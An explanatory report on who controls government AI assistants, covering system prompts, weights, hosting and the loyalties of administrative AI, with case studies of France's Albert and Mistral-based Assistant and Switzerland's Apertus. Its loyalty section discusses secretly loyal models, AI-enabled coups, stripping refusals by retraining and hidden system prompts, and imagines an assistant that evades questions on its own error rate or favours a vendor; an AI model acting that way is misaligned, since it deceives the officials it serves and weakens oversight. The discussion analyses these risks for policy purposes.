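# Government-run open-weight models and the loyalties of administrative AI

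## The layers of a government AI assistant and who controls each

A government AI assistant is a chat program that civil servants use at work, mostly to draft letters, summarise documents and look up rules. It runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Governments now commonly use AI of all kinds. The US federal government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them in service or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

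Some governments rent their AI assistants. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, its commercial service. Other governments want a system that no foreign company can switch off or reshape. France has promised about a million state employees a single "sovereign" assistant for this reason, as described in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026). A government can also self-host, which means downloading a model that its developer has published and running it on machines the state controls. Whether self-hosting prevents outside influence depends on what sits between an official's question and the answer.

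### From the login to the log

Suppose an official in a housing ministry signs in to the assistant and asks what a ten per cent cut in rent subsidies would do to homelessness. Her account identifies her department and determines which documents she may see and which tools the assistant may use on her behalf. Whoever manages the accounts can expand or remove that access for her alone or for the whole ministry.

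The software adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question and sends both to the model. These instructions might require a formal tone or forbid legal advice. They could just as easily tell the model to present government policy in a good light. Officials do not normally see this text, and changing it takes a few minutes and requires no skill beyond writing plain sentences.

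The software then searches a chosen collection of documents and adds the passages that best match the question, a step called retrieval. If the collection includes a study that found an earlier cut raised evictions, the answer can draw on it, but the answer will probably read just as fluently if someone has removed the study.

All this text now goes into the model as numbers. The model combines them with its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, and calculates the probability of each possible next word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during this process. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, has 671 billion of them and uses 37 billion for each fragment, according to Grogan (2026), *The End of the Foundation Model Era*.

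The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre. Whoever operates them can stop the service, filter its inputs or outputs, or load different weights under the same product name. Finally, the system logs the question, the answer, the account and the time. An auditor could use the log to show that answers about rent subsidies changed on a particular date, but a superior could also use it to see which officials had been asking awkward questions.

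Engineers call these layers a stack. Losing control of one layer weakens control of every layer above it, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper mainly about physical assets such as energy supply and fibre. The same applies to a ministry's assistant, because an operator who can swap the weights can undo even the most careful system prompt. But a person who controls only the prompt and the documents also has a good deal of power, and for many purposes doesn't need to change the weights.

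### What it means to hold the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages in which a model gets its weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of answering questions. In post-training, the developer refines the base model. It may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. Much of the character users notice in a model, including its tone, refusals and handling of political subjects, comes from post-training, though the choice of pre-training texts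 also affects it.

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most governments start from weights that someone else produced. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights and sells use of the model under contract. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, but the training data is usually not included. A government can therefore run and modify an open-weight model while knowing rather little about how it was trained. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so outsiders can examine what it learned from.

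Publication is also irreversible, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied or make those people install corrections for flaws in the model. People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this mainly as a danger from criminals, but a ministry that runs the model may also be able to train out refusals that the developer trained in.

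### Who can change what

Four kinds of organisation have a hand in the stack. The developer trained the model. The vendor supplies it or runs it as a service, and is often the developer too. The administrator is the public body or team that configures the assistant for the government. There may also be a separate cloud operator. A sovereign cloud is rented computing meant to be beyond the legal reach of foreign states; France certifies such services under the label SecNumCloud. Contracts differ, but the usual division of powers is roughly this:

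| Layer | Foreign vendor's service | Domestic vendor's model on a sovereign cloud | Open weights run by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Administrator; vendor can suspend the whole customer | Administrator; vendor can suspend service within its contract | Administrator |
| System prompt | Administrator, beneath the vendor's own instructions and usage rules | Administrator, often together with the vendor | Administrator |
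| Documents for retrieval | Administrator | Administrator | Administrator |
| Original training | Developer | Developer, under domestic law | Developer, until the download |
| Later changes to the weights | Developer, which can also retire a version | Developer or vendor, by agreement with the state | Administrator |
| Computers | Vendor or its cloud supplier, under foreign law | Cloud operator, under domestic law | Administrator |
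| Logs | Vendor keeps them; administrator sees what the contract allows | Cloud operator stores them; administrator reads them | Administrator |

The administrator already has much control over the top three rows under every arrangement. A ministry that rents from an American company can choose what goes into the document collection, and can tell the assistant to speak well of the government if the vendor's rules permit it. Self-hosting changes who controls the lower rows. It also removes the vendor from the upper ones, along with the usage policy that could forbid an instruction and the staff who might come across it. A licence may still bind the state on paper, but the developer can't enforce it by cutting off access.

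The US government showed how much such a policy can matter in February 2026, when it designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court the following month. Grogan reads the episode as the government refusing to leave AI for national security to the discretion of private companies with their own usage policies. That is a reason for the state to hold the weights itself, though people worried about state power would note that the vendor's policy had limited what officials could do.

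### Loyal to whom?

The loyalty of an AI system, in the sense that matters here, is a fact about its behaviour: whose instructions or interests it serves when those of several parties conflict. The system need not feel any allegiance. Most requests never test it, because everyone involved wants the same accurate summary. The differences appear in cases like these:

- The developer trained the model to treat contested policies even-handedly. The ministry wants a one-sided defence of the subsidy cut, and the model keeps adding the case against. The developer's wishes have prevailed.
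- An official asks which companies could replace the present supplier, and the answer leans towards keeping it. That serves the vendor.
- The team that runs the assistant has instructed it to stay vague about its own error rate. A minister asks how often it misstates the benefit rules and gets nothing useful. Here the administrator comes before the minister.
- The minister has lawfully decided on the cut, against the advice in the assistant's earlier briefing. An official asks for the letters to tenants and the assistant drafts them properly, as it would for a later minister who restored the subsidy. It is serving the government of the day.
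- The minister wants the letters sent before parliament has approved the change. The assistant declines, or points out that no legal power to do this exists yet. That is loyalty to the law.

Legal writers have tried to borrow a standard from human relationships of trust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for a fiduciary duty, under which the system would act strictly in its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from the law of agency, in which an agent owes loyalty to a principal, the person it acts for. On that view, a company risks breaching this duty whenever it gives its assistant secret instructions in the system prompt that conflict with what the user asked for. Both ideas fit a private client better than a ministry, because the housing official who uses the system acts for someone else, and the system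 should not serve her personal interests.

Public administration has its own standard for this. The UK government's *Civil Service code* requires officials to serve the government "whatever its political persuasion", to comply with the law, and to behave in a way that a future government could also trust. It forbids them to use official resources for party purposes. The UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires the code to include a duty to assist the administration of the time whatever its political complexion. The code also forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice, or to frustrate ministers' decisions by declining to act on them.

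The code gives a fairly clear order of authority when applied to the five cases. The law sets the limits, and the elected government decides within them. The developer, the vendor and the administrator have no claim of their own to the assistant's loyalty, and the administrator's staff are bound by the same duties as their colleagues. This order does not settle hard cases, such as how much legal risk an assistant should accept on a minister's behalf, or what it should do when a court and a cabinet disagree about what the law is. An assistant can only follow somebody's reading of the law, and whoever writes the system prompt has a chance to supply one.

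### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and the power to refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed treatment of what could go wrong. It concerns AI more capable than top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and cyber attack, and its scenarios end in the seizure of a state. Its distinction between two kinds of loyalty is also useful for studying lesser harms from much simpler systems, such as an assistant that drafts letters.

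A system with what the authors call singular loyalty serves one leader or a small group, and may do so openly. In one of their scenarios, a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. The deployment goes ahead despite protests from the press and resignations by officials. A secretly loyal system appears to serve the institution while advancing someone else's interests. The authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, but they also name government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries.

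Open and secret loyalties call for different defences. Citizens, courts and legislatures can see an open loyalty and argue about it, so rules and procurement conditions can address it. Against secret loyalties, the April 2025 paper recommends audits with access to the model's internals and training data, but open-weight downloads usually don't include the training data. The paper judged that training a model to deceive its users took a lot of technical work and that the results were easy to discover, but it expected both to change. Experiments since then have tested how well auditors can find secret loyalties.

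An administrator can make a government assistant openly loyal to a leader using only the layers the administrator controls. The administrator can also create a crude form of secret loyalty without any training, by writing a system prompt that officials never see, although secret loyalty is usually discussed as something hidden in the weights before delivery.

Both kinds matter more because leaders currently depend on employees to carry out their directives, and employees can delay, refuse, or report an order they think illegitimate. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that this dependence shapes what leaders attempt, because they need a justification that their helpers will accept. He cites Ghana, where officers who had taken power in a coup eventually handed it back amid widespread discontent, since the country could not function when people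 no longer wished to cooperate. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* notes that discretion in ordinary government is spread over many individuals, and that career officials usually outlast the president they serve.

Several lawyers expect AI to weaken this check even without becoming superhuman. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argued that the real constraint on presidential power has always been practical rather than constitutional (quoted in DiNapoli 2026). He told Jack Goldsmith that the AI of the next three to five years could massively increase a president's control of the executive. In LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter imagine AI agents that do the work of civil servants and may be "perfectly obedient" to the president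 and his principal officers.

The civil service is meant to obey an elected government, and O'Keefe and his co-authors allow that obedient AI agents might bring gains in efficiency and democratic responsiveness. British officials who stall a lawful policy because they dislike it are breaking the civil service code. But the code does not require perfect obedience. An official who believes an instruction conflicts with it can raise the matter with a manager, then take it to the independent Civil Service Commission, and should report evidence of a crime to the police. If nothing resolves the matter and she cannot carry out the instruction, she must resign. She has no veto, but an improper order has to pass through people who may object and whose resignations others may ask about. An assistant that only drafts letters leaves most of this check intact, because a person still has to sign them.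 The check weakens as the software takes over whole tasks and fewer people have to be asked to carry out an order.

The assistant's own tendency to refuse then takes the officials' place, and possession of the weights brings both benefits and risks. Grogan argues that a government that holds them controls the capability on its own terms and no longer depends on a vendor's policy or finances, because a vendor cannot take back what the state already has. That seems right about withdrawal. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count a vendor's terms of service among the safeguards against abuse because a government cannot alter them alone, and a state that runs its own model is not bound by such terms. The model still has whatever the developer trained into the weights, good or bad, until somebody in the administration trains it out. Whether holding the weights removes outside influence or moves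 control to whoever administers the system depends on how much of the developer's training survives the transfer, and on whether anyone is left who can refuse the administrator.

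## France: from Albert to a Mistral-powered assistant

France has tried two ways of keeping foreign vendors out of its administration's AI. From 2023 its officials downloaded open-weight models, retrained some of them and published the results. Since the end of 2025 the state's main assistant has run on a proprietary model from Mistral AI, a French company that three researchers founded in April 2023. The interministerial digital directorate (DINUM), which operates software that the ministries share, did most of the work in both periods.

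### The models officials retrained

The government presented its first chat tool, Albert, in a press release of 12 December 2023. DINUM's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) described it as "sovereign, free and open", made by and for public officials, and promised that it would show the sources of its answers. "Free" here translates *libre*, meaning that others may use and modify the software. The release also gave a cultural reason for such work, noting that on average less than 0.2 per cent of the data used to train AI models was French.

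Albert was a family of models. French administrations publish theirs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under the account AgentPublic. In 2025 it listed these as current:

| Model | Made by | Starting point | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Tell | DINUM | OpenHermes 2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B | Chat assistant |
| Albert Light | DINUM | Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion weights | Chat assistant |
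| LLaMandement | The tax administration, DGFiP | Meta's Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion weights | Summaries of parliamentary amendments |

In each case officials fine-tuned weights that somebody else had trained. For Guillaume Tell, Mistral trained the original model, an outside developer retrained it to make OpenHermes, and DINUM then fine-tuned OpenHermes. All these models were small, and the largest had about a fiftieth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3. Small models are cheap to run and retrain, which suits a public body with little money, but they store less knowledge and make more mistakes.

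LLaMandement had the most specialised job, summarising parliamentary amendments. When the French parliament debates a budget, its members can table thousands of them, and ministers' staff have to know what each one would change before the government takes a position. The tax administration fine-tuned Llama 2 to write the summaries. Loyalty could matter even in this seemingly clerical task, because a minister who reads only the summary will not notice if it leaves out the best argument for an opposition amendment. Fine-tuning let the tax administration show the model what a good summary looks like without Meta having a say, so any slant in the examples would have been the administration's own.

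At this stage the state held complete copies of the weights. It could run them on its own machines, retrain them and give them to anyone. It did not have Meta's or Mistral's training data, and it had to keep up with both companies' new releases. The AgentPublic page warned that models outside its short list were no longer maintained, and the account already held versions rebuilt on Llama 3. A government that fine-tunes an open model has to repeat the work whenever it wants a better base model.

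The December 2023 press release said that Albert would go to volunteer advisers within months at France Services, a network of local offices where staff help people with benefits, taxes and other paperwork. The pilot did get beyond the announcement, since DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) lists "Albert MFS", apparently the France Services version, among eight AI products developed with the state's AI incubator that year for a total of €1.2 million. But the report's account of AI work singles out three other products as the most notable. It gives usage figures for those, such as the 5,500 hours of teaching videos processed by the transcription tool, and none for Albert MFS. The omission suggests that the pilot fell short of ministers' hopes, though it doesn't prove that DINUM abandoned it or explain why it might have.

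### Albert API

Albert is now mainly the name of an application programming interface (API), a service that other programs send requests to and that most officials never see. A ministry's software sends text to Albert API, which passes it to one of several models and returns the result. According to the OECD's *Albert API* (2026), the service began in 2024 and was still active in July 2026. It provides AI functions for the state's own videoconferencing tool, Visio, its document editor, Docs, and its spreadsheet, Grist.

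The aim was to keep ministries from each buying their own chips and solving the same problems separately. DINUM runs the models centrally and shares the capacity. Its annual report for 2024 says the service used the best open models and was hosted on a SecNumCloud-certified cloud.

Retraining matters less in this arrangement. The state holds copies of models that others have made, and it owns the API through which ministries use them. This makes it less dependent on any one developer. If a developer stops releasing open models, or a better one appears elsewhere, DINUM can change the model without ministries having to rebuild their software. The arrangement also gives DINUM more influence over other administrations' tools, because its staff decide which models are on offer and the service tracks usage across administrations. A ministry that relies on the API still writes its own instructions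 to the model, but it depends on DINUM for the model and the API.

### Why DINUM turned to a company

The gap in spending helps to explain what happened next. The state inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA (2026) found in a joint report that between 2023 and 2025 DINUM had committed €8.7 million to AI, government departments €26.2 million, and France Travail, the public employment agency, €18.7 million. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence in May 2026 that his company was spending a billion on research and development that year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The three public commitments, spread over three years, total about a twentieth of that.

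A directorate with this kind of budget can retrain a small open model but can't train a leading one. Stéphanie Schaer, then head of DINUM, told the same inquiry in April that DINUM's AI budget had stayed at its 2023 level while the cost of running models had grown (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). DINUM had therefore asked ministries to help pay for a common base of computing and models, and she said they had needed little persuading.

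David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, was more worried about quality. He said in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026) that he feared offering tools nobody would use, because officials were already turning to consumer chatbots without permission. This is a serious argument for buying a better model even if the state gives up some control, because a fully state-controlled assistant can't protect files that officials paste into a foreign service instead.

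Government doctrine already favoured the same approach by the time Schaer and Amiel gave evidence. Under the prime minister's circular of 5 February 2026, administrations should first share what already exists, then buy, and build something of their own only as a last resort.

### The November 2025 agreement

DINUM and the economy ministry (Ministère de l'économie) signed the *Convention de délégation de gestion*, which sets out the new arrangement, on 13 November 2025. Under this contract between two parts of the state, the ministry pays DINUM to run a trial. The document refers to DINUM's partnership with Mistral, but it is not the contract with Mistral.

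The agreement's stated purpose is to test Mistral's "proprietary models" in various state digital products until June 2026. DINUM committed to providing a chat assistant before the end of 2025, running on the commercial model Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. The computing would come from a dedicated SecNumCloud installation run with Outscale, a subsidiary of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. DINUM could spend at most €129,849.19 of the ministry's money. The test results were to guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

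French ministers call the resulting assistant sovereign, and by the government's own definition they have a good case. The February 2026 circular defines digital sovereignty as a nation's ability to act autonomously in its strategic fields. This requires the nation to control its technical, operational and regulatory dependence on non-European suppliers, at every level from hardware to services. Schaer quoted the definition to the Assemblée nationale and said that DINUM applies it by seeking immunity from foreign states' extraterritorial laws and the ability to replace any component, so that the state isn't stuck if a supplier becomes a monopoly or goes bankrupt.

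A French company can meet this definition while keeping its weights secret. The definition concerns dependence on suppliers outside Europe and doesn't specify who inside the French state controls a system or who can inspect it. The government described Albert in 2023 as sovereign, free and open, but the model behind the new assistant is only sovereign.

### What the arrangement secures

The clearest gain is in the handling of data. Officials' questions and documents stay in a dedicated installation that a French company operates under French law, so an American court or agency would find it much harder to obtain them than if the ministries had rented a service from an American company. Access to the model is also more secure. Sébastien Lecornu, the prime minister, said in June 2026 that France should not depend on partners who could turn off the tap, a few days after Washington had cut off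 foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable model. No foreign government can order Mistral to cut off access as directly.

The arrangement does less well on Schaer's second test, the ability to replace a component. DINUM has open models on Albert API and could presumably connect the assistant to one if Mistral withdrew or raised its prices. Officials would still have an assistant, though probably a worse one. That fallback is valuable, and DINUM has it only because it kept running open models when it bought a closed one.

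DINUM has even less control over the model's behaviour. The agreement specifies Mistral Medium 3 or a later version, wording that sets a minimum for the model's capability but no standard for its conduct. A later version might write better French and also answer a question about pension reform differently, if Mistral has changed its post-training. Because the model is proprietary, DINUM can stay on the old version only if Mistral agrees to keep supplying it, whereas it could keep using an open-weight model for as long as it liked.

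The November agreement has no clause on who holds the French assistant's weights or who may modify them. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral generally supplies its models in two ways. In one, Mistral hosts the model and charges for each token, the word fragment that a model reads or writes. In the other, Mistral installs its software on the customer's own infrastructure. The customer then pays for the chips and storage, and Mistral charges for a licence and additional services.

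DINUM has contracts with Outscale, for computing capacity, and with Mistral, and the installation is dedicated. That looks closer to the licensed arrangement. If so, a copy of the weights sits on machines reserved for the French state, but this doesn't give DINUM the right to do whatever it likes with them. A licence can forbid the customer to retrain the model, copy it elsewhere or keep it after the contract ends, and a vendor can encrypt the file. Most likely, Mistral owns the weights and any change to them requires its consent. DINUM may have negotiated something better, since its contract with Mistral could contain terms that the agreement with the ministry does not mention.

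### What Mistral will and won't decide

The parliamentary inquiry asked Mensch about ethical limits, with the dispute between Anthropic and the US government in mind. He replied that Mistral, unlike some others, claimed no right to oversee how the armed forces ministry ultimately used its products. He said the armed forces had a democratic legitimacy that a company lacked, and that Mistral's duty was to advise them on what the tools could reliably do.

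Many people would find this more acceptable than a company that overrules elected governments, but it also removes a possible check on them. Mensch was speaking about defence, and the terms for civilian ministries may be different. If the same attitude applies there, though, Mistral would probably not resist a French official who wanted the assistant to present a policy one-sidedly.

He said Mistral's approach to political bias was to have its models follow instructions and to keep bias as low as possible, but he did not claim to have solved the problem. He thought the editorial question mattered mostly for consumer chatbots, which are not Mistral's main business. That is less reassuring when a government gives its whole civil service a general assistant, because officials can ask it anything, much as consumers do. A model trained to follow instructions also gives a lot of influence to whoever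 writes its standing instructions.

Mensch also warned the inquiry that models have a certain politics, and that a Europe without its own models would depend on the choices of Americans and Chinese. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a ministry that uses Mistral Medium still depends on the choices of people at a company, who are subject to French law but unelected.

Mistral's ownership is another uncertainty. In July 2026 Antoine Valentin, a right-wing member of parliament, objected in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that the company's main investors were not European. He presented this as another form of dependence. Mensch had said in May that venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of the shares, and that he would have liked European ones but there had been none. That stake is too small to control the company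 alone, although the figure leaves out other kinds of shareholder. He added that Mistral turned down offers to buy it and aimed for a stock market listing, though this is a statement of intent by the present management. A state running open weights on its own machines would not need to care who bought the company that had trained them.

### From 10,000 testers to a million officials

DINUM distributed 10,000 licences for the assistant between December 2025 and June 2026. *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by the government's directorate for public transformation (DITP) with academic researchers, found that most of the testers it surveyed were satisfied. It also lists strategic dependence among thirteen "debts", meaning drawbacks that become apparent only after a tool has begun to save time.

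Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) gives the eventual goal as making Le Chat, Mistral's own assistant, available to all 5.7 million public servants. But officials received a state product called the Assistant, which DINUM developed around Mistral's model. Since DINUM provides the product, it presumably controls the layers above the model by writing the system prompt, managing the accounts and choosing which documents the Assistant can search.

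Lecornu announced the wider rollout on 16 June 2026. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reported that the Assistant would go to one million of the country's 2.6 million civil servants, and that installation should cost around €700,000. Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) reported the same day that the government had barred officials from using services such as ChatGPT. DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), published that month, offers a common framework for using AI at work but has no regulatory force in itself. On 18 June the civil service directorate began negotiating a framework agreement with the unions, according to DGAFP's *Déploiement et utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique* (2026).

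The price works out at 70 cents per official. Mensch had told the Assemblée nationale that one of Mistral's models cost €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens. At that rate, 70 cents would pay for fewer than 250,000 tokens of output, or a few hundred pages, with nothing left for reading documents. DINUM may well pay less, or pay in some other way, but €700,000 can hardly be the full cost of serving a million people for long.

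By October the government was worrying about this kind of bill. La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reported that ministers were considering limits on officials' use of AI, because paying by the token was inflating costs, and had urgently asked DINUM to draw up rules. The report concerned AI in general, and the Assistant may be on different terms. Still, it points to a form of dependence that people tend to overlook when they talk about sovereignty. A state that runs open weights on chips it already owns pays little beyond electricity for each additional question, but if it pays by the token, the vendor's prices partly determine how many questions its officials can afford to ask.

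The Assistant was available to civil servants by August, according to Brandsit's *France is focusing on sovereignty and domestic artificial intelligence*. The government had scheduled the general rollout for the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published how many of the million had received access by early December, or the terms on which Mistral has supplied the model since the trial ended in June. In July, Valentin asked where the Assistant for all officials would run and whether the hosting was certified. Amiel had told parliament in May that the trial version ran on Outscale's SecNumCloud service. If the government intends to keep it there, it could easily say so. Publishing the clauses on weights, version changes and the end of the contract would be even more informative.

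### Who runs it, and what changes in January

DINUM has about 250 staff in Paris, Rennes and Lyon and a budget of around €55 million. It is a service of the prime minister, who directs it jointly with the minister for public action and accounts. The government chooses its head, and in June 2026 the Council of Ministers appointed Walter Arnaud, as Le Monde Informatique's *Walter Arnaud nommé à la tête de la Dinum* reported. He came from the defence procurement agency, where he had been deputy to the director responsible for the defence industry.

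Members of the inquiry saw that this position could be awkward. Philippe Latombe, its chairman, asked Schaer what DINUM could do about the economy and finance ministry's approach to Palantir, an American data analysis company, when the minister who oversees DINUM was attached to that ministry. Schaer answered that the case concerned classified systems, which a 2019 decree puts outside DINUM's remit. DINUM has some real power over other systems, since ministries need its approval to start a digital project worth more than €15 million and, under a recent change, to buy hosted software costing more than €2 million a year. It issues about twenty opinions a year on large projects and publishes them. But DINUM operates the Assistant itself, so its opinion on that product would carry less weight than its opinions on other projects.

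On 1 January 2027 DINUM will become Ariane, the state's "reference authority" for AI and digital matters. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* confirms that Ariane will take over DINUM's responsibilities. The most important new power in the decree of 26 November 2026 is that Ariane will be able to make its digital tools compulsory for state services. This is more practical than the name implies. SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026), an analysis by a French consultancy, notes that the name suggests a regulator of AI. A ministry can obtain a temporary exemption from using the tools if it gives reasons.

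This is a considerable change from April, when Schaer told the Assemblée nationale that ministries could still buy alternatives to several of DINUM's newer office tools, and that DINUM would not impose them. Where the state did insist on a single tool, such as Visio or the messaging service Tchap, it relied on a circular from the prime minister.

Amiel made the case for centralising to the Assemblée nationale in May. He said ministries and even individual departments were running their own digital projects, at extra cost and under conflicting rules, while suppliers had to approach many offices and got different answers. A single authority, he argued, could make large agreements for everyone and negotiate better prices and quality. He mentioned chat assistants as a tool that almost every official could use. Under the same reorganisation, the directorate for public transformation will focus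 on public services and the people who use them.

Ariane need not make the Assistant compulsory, and the government may decide that a ban on foreign chatbots is enough. If the Assistant did become compulsory, a ministry that distrusted its answers could no longer use something else and would have to explain its doubts to the body that runs it. A badly chosen document collection or a slanted system prompt would also affect every ministry at once, whereas today some of them would be using other tools and might notice the difference. But auditors would have one system to examine instead of dozens, and a buyer with a million users could ask Mistral for rights that a single ministry could not, including the right to keep a fixed version of the model or to retrain it. Using those rights takes skilled people, and Amiel has promised to bring several hundred digital jobs back into the state from 2027,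 particularly in cybersecurity and AI.

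## How other governments obtain their models

France could turn to Mistral when its own small models fell behind. Most countries have no company like it, and governments that don't want to rent everything from an American vendor have tried three other routes, which differ in who shapes the weights. Switzerland paid researchers to train a model from scratch. Singapore adapts weights trained by other developers to the languages of its region. Japan and Germany have built platforms that can run several models, so that they don't depend on a single developer.

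### Apertus, a model trained with public money

Apertus is a fully open model from ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips at once. They list contributors from universities, the supercomputing centre and a law firm but none from a ministry, so the officials who might use this publicly funded model did not design it. Spain has taken the same route with ALIA, a family of models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained from scratch.

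The Swiss team used only openly available text. It excluded pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt, a file websites use to give crawlers instructions, and it applied opt-outs as of January 2025 to older collections too. It also filtered out toxic text and personal information. These are mainly legal and ethical choices, but they affect what the model learns about politics, because a newspaper that blocks AI crawlers contributes nothing to its training data on Swiss public life.

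The paper is unusually open about values. For uncontroversial subjects, the team scored possible answers with an existing reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. For moral and political subjects, it wanted a Swiss standard, so it wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which runs just over two pages and draws on neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. Article 10 requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans" and rules out any power-seeking by the system. It doesn't specify which humans, so it would give a model little guidance if a minister and a parliament disagreed.

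The team then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each of the eleven articles. On average, 97.3 per cent of those who passed an attention check and had an opinion agreed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that the Charter captures shared Swiss values, but people in most countries would probably also approve of articles about clear answers and preventing harm. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first, and collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the eleven, was among the lowest.

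To use the Charter in training, the team gave its full text to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, along with a question and a possible answer. Qwen had to respond with only a rating from 1 to 9, without any reasoning. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one, so an answer equally likely to get a 6 or a 7 scored 6.5. Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs.

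The last step uses these scores to adjust the weights. Apertus had already written ten answers to each question, and the reward for any answer is the share of those ten that it equals or beats, so an answer that scores at least as well as eight of them gets 0.8. Training makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model.

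A Chinese model, Qwen, therefore interpreted the Swiss Charter. The team tested Qwen as a judge by having it make good answers worse in steps, then comparing its scores with the known order. This shows at most that Qwen can recognise damage it has done itself, not that it interprets neutrality or federalism as a Swiss reader would. Many of the answers it scored also came from other developers' models. The Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch but still relied on foreign models when shaping its values. This doesn't make Apertus loyal to Alibaba, and others can repeat the scoring with a different judge because the team published its data and code.

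The institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it can understand images and audio and is better at reasoning and following instructions. The developers continued training the old weights, using 2 trillion more tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion more for the smaller one. On the download page, swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they promise new weights at least twice a year, partly to act on requests to delete personal data. They strongly advise users to update every six months. An administration that updates also accepts any other changes in the model's behaviour, but unlike DINUM with Mistral's proprietary model, it can compare the versions first and keep the old one.

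### Who uses Apertus in Switzerland

The canton of Ticino is the clearest case of a government using Apertus. Ticino's official language is Italian, so its staff translate a great deal, and many of the documents are confidential. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton's computing centre installed a translation tool in its own data centre. Artificialy, a local company, built the tool by fine-tuning the smaller Apertus model on translations, including some done by people.

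In Artificialy's own tests, Apertus scored 90 per cent before fine-tuning and 94 per cent afterwards, against 91.4 per cent for Meta's Llama Scout. The company's earlier tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Rudi Belotti, who runs systems at the computing centre, said the openness of Apertus was an important reason for the switch, because the canton felt obliged to use ethical software and could be sure where the training data came from.

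About 100 employees were to test the tool first. By July, CSCS was describing it as a working service, and an Apertus developer told ti&m, a Swiss IT company, that Ticino was using the model productively. The cantonal migration office benefits most, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Loyalty matters in this work too, because an official who can't read Ukrainian would have difficulty noticing that a translation had made an applicant's letter sound less urgent. Although the canton controls the machines, Artificialy made the last changes to the model's weights.

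Elsewhere in Switzerland, most uses of Apertus are trials. The developer who spoke to ti&m mentioned pilots at the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich. The Zurich pilot is a parallel version of ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions. According to Liip, the agency that built the tool, the main version runs OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's cloud in Europe.

Other Swiss administrations rely on foreign models. The federal administration as a whole translates a million standard pages a month with DeepL Pro, a German commercial service, according to slides by Tschan (2026) of the Federal Chancellery. The federal government's experimental in-house assistant, Gov-GPT, ran on Meta's Llama in March 2025, before Apertus existed. In *Bundesrat experimentiert mit eigener KI* (2025), EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) welcomed the local hosting but objected to the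 American model. In Basel, DCC-BS's *Hosted Models & AI APIs* lists Google's Gemma 4 as the successor to models from Alibaba and Meta in translation and report-writing tools.

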